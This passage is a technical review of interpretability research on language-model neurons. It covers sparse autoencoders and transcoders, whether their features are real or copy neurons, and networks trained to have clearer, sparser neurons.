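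### Why a long list is not a count

The researchers chose the figure of 34 million features before training, so it does not show how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has at this point in the network. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 35 per cent in the middle one and 2 per cent in the smallest. Leaving out the dead features gives roughly 11.7, 2.7 and 1.0 million respectively, so the count still depends on the number chosen before training.

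The penalty can create extra entries. In the example above, a French recipe incurs a penalty of 15λ when the autoencoder uses "French" and "recipe" together. A single "French recipe" feature pointing along (9, 8, 4) would need a strength of only 12.7, which reduces the penalty to 12.7λ. If French recipes are common enough and the list has room, training can add this third feature even though the layer only combines the other two. A top-k rule also favors the combined feature, because it takes up one of the k allowed active features instead of two.

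Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to replace the length of the list with an effective number. They calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activity over many inputs and take the exponential of the entropy:

$$F = e^{H} \qquad\qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The effective number of features, F, is 4 when four features have equal shares of the activity, and 2.6 when one has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each. The researchers divide F by the number of neurons and take a ratio above 1 as a sign of superposition. In small networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In Pythia-70M, it peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined.

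Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference. This holds for compressing a stream of symbols, but not for the geometry of a layer. Four features that vary independently need four orthogonal directions to avoid interference, even if three of them are rarely active. Rare activity lowers F, so the ratio of F to neurons can be below 1 in a layer of three neurons that still needs superposition. The measure also reflects the autoencoder's mistakes, including any feature it has split in two. It is more useful for comparing layers or training runs than for counting a model's features.

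### Good scores from nearly random directions

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations and how easily people or models can describe its features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores mean that an autoencoder has found the right features. They generated artificial activations with 100 entries each from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct total number of features and the correct number active at a time.

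When all the features were equally common, the plain top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The top-k autoencoder recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

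This test is demanding. With 20 of 3,200 features active, the sparse recovery formula, k ln(N/k), implies that recovery needs about 102 dimensions, ignoring constants, and these activations had 100. In the uneven version, about a third of the features appeared on fewer than one input in 10,000. But the top-k autoencoder succeeded in the even version, so the data contained enough information to find the directions. The other three reconstructed the activations fairly well without finding the directions.

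No list of true features exists for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different check there. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B in the usual way, then trained others whose decoder directions had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions:

| Measure | Fully trained | Nearly random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
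| Accuracy in telling from a description whether a text activates the feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, the researchers replace features active on "Paris" with those active on "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

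The scores are very close, but the "nearly random" features could still have moved a long way towards meaningful directions. A direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point can also have an overlap of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02.

In a stricter test with completely random decoder directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Accuracy in detecting concepts did not fall when the researchers compared the two kinds at another sparsity level. Training could still determine which texts activated each feature, which helps explain this result. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random and trained only the thresholds and the decoder, about 30 per cent of the features still had description scores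 above 0.7. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a recognisable concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders, which seems right. A clear description of a feature shows that its activations follow a pattern in the text, but as Shi and colleagues point out, the network might not use that feature.

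### The model's own neurons as a baseline

An autoencoder also has to provide something that the model's neurons do not. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) treated each neuron as a learned feature, with its activation as the strength and its write weights as the direction. They ran the same eight tests on neurons and learned features in five language models, and the scores fell in similar ranges. People who inspected them by hand found recognisable concepts almost equally easily in both.

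One of the tests trains a simple classifier on a few units to detect properties such as sentiment. The average accuracies in a middle layer of two models were as follows:

| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder features | 0.854 | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Only the ten most active neurons per token | 0.768 | 0.832 |
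| Model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The neurons score nearly as well as the learned features, but an untrained model does too, which makes the test weak evidence about which units are better. The other results are mixed. In Gemma-2-2B, the learned features sometimes split a simple concept, such as "starts with S", across several entries, while the neurons almost never did. But the ten most active neurons reproduced only 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70 per cent for the autoencoder.

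Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features had no similar neuron in the layer the transcoder was trained to imitate. They suspect that these features may be artifacts of the transcoder. But the result would be the same if the features were real and the model spread each one over many neurons.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked more closely at the features that do have a matching neuron. They studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, which all have gated neurons.

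A gated neuron has two sets of read weights, g_i and v_i, but the comparison needs a single read direction. When g_i · x is large, the activation is roughly the product of g_i · x and v_i · x. If these factors are similar in size, a positive activation rises fastest as x moves along g_i + v_i, and a negative activation falls fastest along g_i − v_i. The researchers therefore treated each neuron as two units, one that reads along g_i + v_i and writes u_i, and one that reads along g_i − v_i and writes −u_i. They counted a transcoder feature as a copy, or "neuron feature", if its read and write directions both overlap strongly with those of the same unit.

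The researchers used a minimum overlap of 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others. Either is far beyond what chance would produce in thousands of dimensions. The table gives the share of all feature activity that came from copies in some of the transcoders:

| Model | Overlap above 0.6, one layer two thirds of the way through | Overlap above 0.7, average over the second half of the layers |
|---|---|---|
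| Gemma 3 1B | 58% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 34% |

By the looser measure, copies accounted for more than half of the activity in most transcoders. By the stricter one, they accounted for at least half in seven of the 13 and for 14 to 48 per cent in the others. Copies made up a much smaller share of the listed features than of the activity. In the Gemma 3 4B layer, they were 9 per cent of the features but 64 per cent of the activity, because they were active far more often than the rest. In that model, copies were rare in the earliest layers and accounted for about half of the activity in layers around the middle.

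A copy was typically active about a third as often as its neuron, in a subset of the same contexts. Copies also appear in autoencoders. In one trained on the output of an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B, 4 per cent of the features matched a neuron by a looser standard of 0.5, and these features accounted for 19 per cent of the activity.

### Which features are stable

If a feature belongs to the model, training the dictionary again should find it again. Work by Paulo and Belrose had already shown that sparse autoencoders trained from different random weights disagree on most of their features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated this test with pairs of top-k transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted how many features had a close match in the second run:

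| Length of list | Features that recur | Copies of neurons | Copies that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten copies recurred. Among the other features, the share that recurred fell from 9 per cent in the shortest list to about 1 per cent in the longest. Making the list 30 times as long only doubled the number of recurring features, to roughly the number of units in the layer. The layer has 20,480 units, two for each of its 10,240 neurons.

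This result depends on how the researchers trained the transcoder. With JumpReLU and a list of 262,000 features, they found about 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 copies of neurons. So at least 54,000 features recurred in a second run without matching any neuron. The researchers leave explaining these features to future work. Until then, the claim that copies are the only stable part of a transcoder holds for one training method but not in general.

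In top-k training, most features that did not copy a neuron moved little from their random starting directions. Their read directions had a median overlap of 0.48 with those starting directions, compared with nearly zero for features that did copy one. In the JumpReLU run, most live features moved a good deal whether or not they copied a neuron.

The starting weights were random, so the copies could not have got their alignment from them, but the choice of starting weights does affect how many copies there are. When the researchers started the read directions at those of neurons, 92 per cent of features kept an overlap above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11 per cent after a random start. The reconstruction was about as good either way, so its quality does not determine which set of read directions is right.

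### Which features match the layer's computation

Another test measures how closely a transcoder's response to small changes in its input matches the real layer's. It compares their Jacobians, which are tables of how fast each entry of the output changes with each entry of the input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The copies alone gave about the same figure, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. So the other features help to reproduce the layer's outputs but capture little of its response to small changes. The test does not cover large changes, such as switching a feature off.

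The researchers also kept only the few most active neurons in each MLP layer and compared the resulting predictions with the original model's. Without any adjustment, the predictions matched poorly. After the researchers trained a linear correction to each layer's output, the predictions were closer to the original than those of models with transcoders, although the layer outputs were less accurate. They conclude that some of what a transcoder reconstructs does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the correction was trained directly to match the original model's predictions, whereas the transcoders were trained to imitate the layers' outputs.

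Researchers already knew that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B were important for addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder that write to the same small set of directions. Of these, 63 closely matched the neurons' write weights and 24 matched only moderately. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94 to 31 per cent, almost as far as switching off the neurons did.

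The researchers call the 24 features artefacts of training because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But these features do matter once the 63 closely matched features are gone. Removing only those 63 left accuracy at 75 per cent, while removing the full set left it at 31 per cent. The transcoder may have divided the work of some neurons between several features, so that when only some are removed, the rest can compensate.

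### Clarity at different activation levels

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how clear neurons and transcoder features are by giving a language model ten texts that activate one unit, ten that activate another, and one more text that activates one of the two. The model had to identify which unit the last text activates. Neurons and transcoder features scored about the same when all the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but neurons scored noticeably lower when the texts came from the whole range of activations.

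A neuron can therefore have a clear main role while the rest of its activity is less clear. This agrees with the studies of neuron descriptions that found strong activations easier to explain, so a statement such as "neurons are as clear as learned features" needs to specify the range of activations it covers.

Learned features had their largest advantage on two-word phrases such as "public health". The researchers chose 1,500 phrases and looked in the first six layers for the single neuron and the single learned feature that best detected each one. They then checked whether the text that most activated the chosen unit contained the phrase:

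| Model | Units | Phrases for which the top text contained the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder features | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model | Neurons in the experts | 20.1% |

The neurons do carry the information, since in each of the six layers tested in Gemma 3 4B, a classifier using eight neurons detected the phrases slightly better than one using a single learned feature. This fits what Gurnee and colleagues found in the early layers of Pythia models. The large gap between the Gemma and Qwen transcoders is a reason for caution about the exact figures. For Qwen, a plain top-k transcoder detected the phrases about as well as the version in the table, but only 2.6 per cent of its chosen features passed the check.

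A smaller case comes from a later layer. Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", and three neurons in layer 22 were active on that word. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "Teddy". None of them stands for red alone. One transcoder had a feature whose strongest activations were all on "red", and its write direction was approximately a sum of neurons' write directions:

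$$d_{\text{red}} \approx 0.68\,u_{5039} + 0.38\,u_{7405} + 0.15\,u_{10100} + 0.09\,u_{4137}$$

Neuron 5039 responds to "red" and "transparent", and neuron 7405 responds to colours. The sum of their directions had an overlap of 0.85 with the direction of a feature learned by one transcoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. A different transcoder learned a copy of neuron 5039, which also responded to both words.

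### Two readings of the copies

These results support the view that neurons are better units than researchers believed in 2023. Transcoders start from random weights and can learn almost any directions, yet many of their most active features end up aligned with single neurons. Those features reappear when training is repeated, and they account for most of the match with the layer's Jacobian. If a researcher mainly wants to explain what a late layer does, training a transcoder may add work and errors without much insight.

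On the other reading, the copies are a product of the task. A transcoder learns to imitate a layer made of neurons, so copying an important neuron is an effective way to lower its error, whether or not that neuron has one meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary MLP layers to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B, and one the same size as the original reproduced 73 per cent of the original's neurons, although nothing in the experiment rewarded clarity. The copied "red" and "transparent" neuron shows that a copy can be polysemantic. The features that do not copy neurons include those for phrases and for "red", which are the cases dictionary learning was meant to solve.

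The two readings are largely compatible. Copying shows that a neuron is a real part of the computation, and the clarity tests show that its strongest activations often have one main theme. Neither shows that neurons capture everything the layer represents. The phrase and "red" features are clear, but the researchers say they are uncertain how far the model itself represents them. Settling this would require changing such a feature without changing the other features that share its neurons, then checking whether later layers respond specifically to it. The 54,000 recurring JumpReLU features would be good ones to test first.

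The results also cover only 13 transcoders, all of which imitate dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. All judgements of clarity came from language models or other automatic measures.

### Splitting a neuron's weights

One can also keep the neurons and try to break each one into simpler parts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a method for this called ROTATE, which uses only the model's weights, without running the model on any text.

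The method computes the product v · t of a direction v with every token's vector t, then measures the kurtosis of these products over the vocabulary. A direction that stands for one concept should have large values for a few related tokens and values near zero for the rest, which gives a high kurtosis. For example, the kurtosis is about 98 if 1 per cent of tokens have a value of 1 and the others 0, but only 1 if half the tokens have a value of 1. As a check, the researchers compared neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept-linked neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of the random neurons in one model and 95 per cent in another.

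Given a neuron's weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a rotated copy v that minimises

$$L = 1 - \cos(w, v) - \lambda \log(1 + \mathrm{kurtosis}(v))$$

Here cos(w, v) is the overlap of the two directions after each is scaled to length 1. This term keeps v close to the original weights. Without it, the search could return any clear direction in the model. The researchers call each direction they find a vocabulary channel. After finding one, the method hides the tokens with the largest values and searches again. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each weight vector.

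They tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model wrote a description of each channel from its top tokens and texts that match it, so this step did use data. It then wrote new texts that fitted the description and others that didn't. The fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others for 46 to 71 per cent of the channels, depending on the layer. The best figures for features from a sparse autoencoder were 34 to 49 per cent. In a second test, a judge chose which of five descriptions explained why a text activated the neuron. It picked the matching channel's description 49 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

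The result suggests that a neuron's own weights are a better source for describing that neuron than these autoencoders are. It does not show that ROTATE finds better features of the model, because the autoencoders in this comparison were trained on the residual stream, not to break down neurons. Descriptions combined from channels were also preferred to descriptions based on top-activating texts in most comparisons, with the clearest advantage on moderately strong activations. On the strongest activations, they roughly tied with descriptions based on both texts and weights.

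The researchers also removed single channels from the weights. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts that matched the removed channel and hardly changed on other texts. This result follows partly from the method, because they assigned each text to the channel that had the largest product with its input vector, and removing the channel subtracts a multiple of that product. In a more independent test, they removed channels from the write weights. The removed channel's tokens then appeared 87 to 90 per cent less often when the model decoded the vector, whereas removing a different channel made them appear slightly more often.

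Researchers chose the number of channels, 50, just as they chose the 34 million entries in the dictionary, so these numbers don't measure how many meanings a neuron has or how many features a model has. Different inputs can activate a neuron through different read channels, but its write channels are all added to the residual stream together. The method works best in middle and late layers, where weights align well with the vocabulary, and less well in early layers, where computation seems to be most shared among neurons.

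## Networks trained to have clearer neurons

Dictionary learning and ROTATE look for clearer units inside a model that is already trained. Researchers can also train a network to have clearer neurons. If that network predicts equally well with the same amount of computation, shared neurons are only a by-product of the usual way of training. If it predicts worse or needs far more computation, sharing probably helps the network.

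### Units with assigned concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, each unit of one layer has an assigned concept, and the model must make its predictions from those units. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, notes that the training data need labels for the concepts as well as for the task. Developers can take the concepts from a knowledge base or a list of common English words, or ask a language model for them. The early versions that handled text only sorted it into categories. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extended the design to models that generate text.

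A much larger example is the 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs released in February 2026 and described in *Steerling-8B* (2026). It learns to fill in hidden tokens, a block at a time, instead of predicting only the next one. To obtain the labels, according to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company collected hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller model to label over a trillion tokens of text. People checked only a sample. In a blind test covering 34 concepts, people rated how well each concept's name fitted a list of words associated with it. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

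The labels apply to chunks of text, not to single tokens. If k_t is the activation of the unit for "shopping" at token t, between 0 and 1, the model's estimate that the chunk involves shopping is

$$K = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

The added loss is −ln K if the chunk has the label and −ln(1 − K) if it does not. With activations of 0, 0.5 and 0.6 on three tokens, K is 0.8, so the added loss is 0.22 if the chunk has the label and 1.61 if it does not. Training sums the added losses over all the concepts, multiplies the sum by a constant and adds the result to the ordinary loss.

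Each concept also has a vector. Just before scoring the possible tokens, the model multiplies each vector by its concept's activation and adds up the results, so one can calculate exactly how much each labelled unit contributed to a token's score. But 33,000 concepts cannot describe everything in a text, so the model also has a larger set of unlabelled units and a remainder that neither set captures. Guide Labs counts both labelled and unlabelled units when it measures how much of a prediction passes through the concept units. If the labelled units contributed 1 to a score, the unlabelled ones 8 and the remainder 1, this measure would be 90 per cent, although the labelled units contributed only 10 per cent.

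Unlabelled information can also pass through the labelled units, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the unit for "French" has an activation of 0.99 on French news and 0.95 on French recipes. Both values fit the label well, but the final layer can use the difference to predict words such as "beurre". Doing so lowers the ordinary loss, so training encourages it, even though the unit's label shows only "French". Guide Labs sometimes replaces the activations with the correct labels during training so that the final layer cannot rely on such differences. It does this at every step at first and less often later. This method reduces the incentive for leakage but does not remove it.

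A commenter in an online discussion of *Steerling-8B* objected that training units to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts do not drive its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this objection because a labelled unit's contribution to a score is real, but it does not show that the label fully describes what the unit represents. The concept units also come after the transformer, so the neurons in its MLP layers have no labels and may be as polysemantic as those in any other model.

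### Rewards and penalties without labels

A developer can also reward a general property of units and leave training to decide what each one detects. Leavitt and Morcos did this in 2020 with the selectivity index, the measure of how strongly a unit prefers one class of image that Morcos and colleagues had used in their ablation study. They trained image classifiers with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha S$$

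where L_class is the ordinary classification loss and S is the average selectivity. A positive α rewards selective units, and a negative one penalises them. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, whereas moderate penalties did little harm and sometimes raised it. Classifiers evidently don't need units that respond to a single class. But this says little about clarity in general, because the index measures selectivity for classes, not for features.

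For language models, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinearity so that the neurons in a layer compete. If z_i is neuron i's total, its activation is

$$a_i = z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Totals of (3, 1, 0) become about (2.53, 0.11, 0), so the leading neuron keeps most of its value. But (2, 2, 2) becomes (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), which makes it harder to represent something with several equally active neurons. Oskin (2026) recounts in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* that more neurons looked interpretable at first glance, with little harm to the model, but that the change could also hide features. A feature spread over many neurons produces only weak activations, so someone who inspects each neuron's strongest activations will miss it, although later layers can still add the weak signals together.

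Oskin's own design, a transformer with 125 million parameters, illustrates another way for such pressure to go wrong. Its MLP units combine two quantities, A and B, each between 0 and 1. Some units compute AB, which is high only if both are present, and others compute A(1 − B), for A without B. To make these quantities decisive, Oskin added a penalty of v(1 − v) for each value v. The penalty is largest at 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1. Its average over many tokens is

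$$\text{average of } v(1-v) = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{variance}$$

where μ is the average of v. Suppose one quantity is 1 on the 1 per cent of tokens in French and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0.01 and its variance is 0.0099, so its penalty is zero. A quantity that is always 0 also has a penalty of zero, and reaching that state doesn't require detecting anything.

With the first penalty, only 2 per cent of the quantities in the MLP layers ended up both decisive and responsive to the text. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 240, compared with 153 for the same model without the penalty in its MLP layers. Oskin then added a second penalty for any quantity whose variance was below 0.003. This raised the share of decisive, responsive quantities to 25 per cent and lowered perplexity to 144. Letting each unit learn how much of an ordinary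 GELU neuron to blend in raised the share to 78 per cent, and he describes the resulting model's prediction quality as on a par with a conventional model's.

The 78 per cent calls for caution because it partly reflects what the training aimed for: the second penalty uses the same variance threshold as the count. Oskin also trained each version only once. A decisive unit can still have two meanings, because a unit that is exactly 1 on both French text and recipes incurs no penalty. Only 39 per cent of the MLP units had an output that Oskin could decode to a nameable category of words.

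### Fewer connections per neuron

In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues restricted the connections instead of the activations. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in every table of weights and set the others to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. The zeroed weights still received gradients, so a lost connection could return if it became useful.

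With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. Spreading one feature over many neurons also uses up more of the limited connections, because each neuron needs its own. Gao and colleagues expected both effects to make clearer neurons more likely.

They tested this on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a second training procedure searched for the smallest set of components that gave a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the correct answer, when all other components were replaced with their average activations. The circuits that remained in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's components from the full sparse model badly damaged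 its performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active on both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. This task uses 9 of the 41 connections between the rest of the model and the two neurons and parts of the attention head.

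Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects every open bracket and averages this signal over the context. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 80 tokens only 0.025. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close a long nested list incorrectly, and it did. They also made it err by adding an extra open bracket in an earlier comment. This is stronger evidence than the size of a circuit, because a description of a few components correctly predicted unexpected mistakes by the complete model.

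The sparse models still have polysemantic components. Only some neurons in the circuits had a single meaning throughout the training text. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

A later replication with three tasks in ordinary English also found smaller circuits in sparse models in most comparisons. But it found that the search procedure can produce a tidy circuit that misrepresents the model, because choosing which components to remove is a kind of training and can create behaviour that was not there. In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. There is no reason for the model to do this, yet a circuit of about 30 components gave the required word a probability of about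 95 per cent. Predicting "he" or "she" equally well took about 10 components.

Another test used sentences with two names, in which the final pronoun had to match the first person named. In every example used to search for circuits, one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the complete model was right on 81 per cent of such sentences. Some components also had different roles in the circuit and in the complete model.

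These tests set the removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. When the replication used averages, its circuits were larger, at around 100 components for the simple pronoun task, and may have been more faithful. The criticism is also about how circuits are found, so it leaves open whether sparse training makes the neurons themselves clearer. But it is a good reason to trust the bracket result more than the sixteenfold difference in size, because the researchers checked the bracket result on the complete model.

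### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights in MLP layers instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the prediction changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "inside a number". In separate tests, they then put the weight back only where the rule applied and only where it did not.

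Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0040. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0006, the rule recovers 85 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0036, those positions account for only 10 per cent. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable if the rule recovered at least 75 per cent of the effect and the other positions accounted for at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that applies everywhere would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

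| Model | Rule works on the text used to write it | Rule works on new text | Rule works reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and training text. By the strictest measure, the share of interpretable weights is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. The Python model's higher figure could partly reflect the regularity of code. The percentages exclude weights that are zero. Even in the best case, a reliable short rule exists for only about one in seven of the remaining weights. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse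 models, the share is roughly a quarter.

Few weights in the dense models have a large effect on their own. This makes the models' rules harder to test and may also mean that a single weight is too small a unit for explaining a dense model.

### A few active neurons out of thousands

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active, without restricting the weights. Their five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. For every token, each MLP layer keeps the eight largest activations and sets the others to zero.

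To measure clarity, a language model described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons based on the texts that activated it most, then judged which of 20 other texts would activate it. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
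| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 |

Width alone made neurons only slightly clearer, and most of the improvement came from the limit on activity. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable theme for each, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. But the stories have a simple vocabulary and repetitive plots, so a neuron for "the moral of the story" probably forms more easily here than in a model trained on the whole web.

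The circuits were also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95 per cent of the probability of "eat". When the researchers removed only those 11, the model retained about 20 per cent of that probability. Of 15 other prompts, 14 needed at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. The researchers chose the neurons separately for each prompt, so the warning in the replication about tidy but unfaithful circuits also applies here.

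They then trained a smaller dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons, and its weights reflected the mixture. This directly demonstrates that compressing a layer can turn clear neurons into polysemantic ones. It doesn't establish whether an ordinary language model is a compressed version of some clearer network, since here the clear network existed first.

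Researchers can also use the same model to test dictionary learning, because they know that its neurons are the features the method should find. A transcoder trained on one layer learned write directions whose average overlap with the nearest true directions was 0.71, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. Both were given the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time, which researchers would not know for an ordinary model.

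### More neurons with the same number of weights

Clearer neurons can also improve accuracy when a network has too few neurons. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 8 neurons to detect whether all four inputs were on in at least one of eight groups. They then split each neuron in two, giving each half some of the original read weights. The halves also needed write weights, so they removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same. They then continued training all the networks.

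The original network reached 78.7 per cent accuracy. The 16 half-neurons reached 99.4 per cent when Kong and colleagues kept the inputs of each group together, and 88.7 per cent when they split the inputs at random. Keeping the groups together requires knowledge of the task that nobody has for a language model, so the random split is the more relevant result.

Random splitting helps because it reduces the opportunities for two groups to share a neuron much more than it reduces the opportunities to detect one group. Suppose each input of a neuron goes to one of its two halves at random. A half-neuron can detect a group only if it reads all four of the group's inputs, and the chance that all four go to the same half is 1 in 8. The chance that all eight inputs of two groups go to the same half is 1 in 128. With eight original neurons, each group still has one suitable half-neuron on average.

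The gains were largest when there were many groups for each neuron, as expected if sharing caused the errors. They levelled off beyond about 16 groups for 8 neurons. Kong and colleagues also improved image classifiers by widening them in this way, but did not test transformers.

### The cost of clarity in larger models

Splitting neurons keeps the number of weights fixed, but the other methods show that clarity usually uses up some resource. In the children's-story models, the sparse layer needed eight times as many neurons as a dense layer to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to their trained models, in which M is the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream and K is the number allowed to be active:

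$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide compensates for this. That is a modest drawback, but the formula behind these figures comes from five-layer models trained on one kind of text. Very wide, very sparse layers also wasted capacity: in the widest layer with eight active neurons, 23 per cent of the neurons were almost never active.

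Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that training still calculates gradients for all the weights it sets to zero. With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the total without adding nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way.

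They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with small networks that translate activations between the two. In a four-layer pair, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. Editing a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon worked less well.

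Steerling-8B is a much larger test, but of labelled units rather than clearer MLP neurons. Guide Labs, the company that makes the model, trained models with and without these concept units over a thousandfold range of computation. It reports that models with the units performed slightly worse, and that the gap did not grow with scale. The units make up 4 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model's weights. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, but those models also differ in their data and design. The figures come from Guide Labs and do not include the work of labelling the training text.

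The evidence for MLP neurons comes from much smaller models. When trained on the same kind of text, these models can develop clear or polysemantic neurons, depending on how many neurons are allowed to be active and how many connections they have. Learning to predict text therefore doesn't have to produce polysemantic neurons, but they seem to help a network predict well with fewer neurons and less computation.
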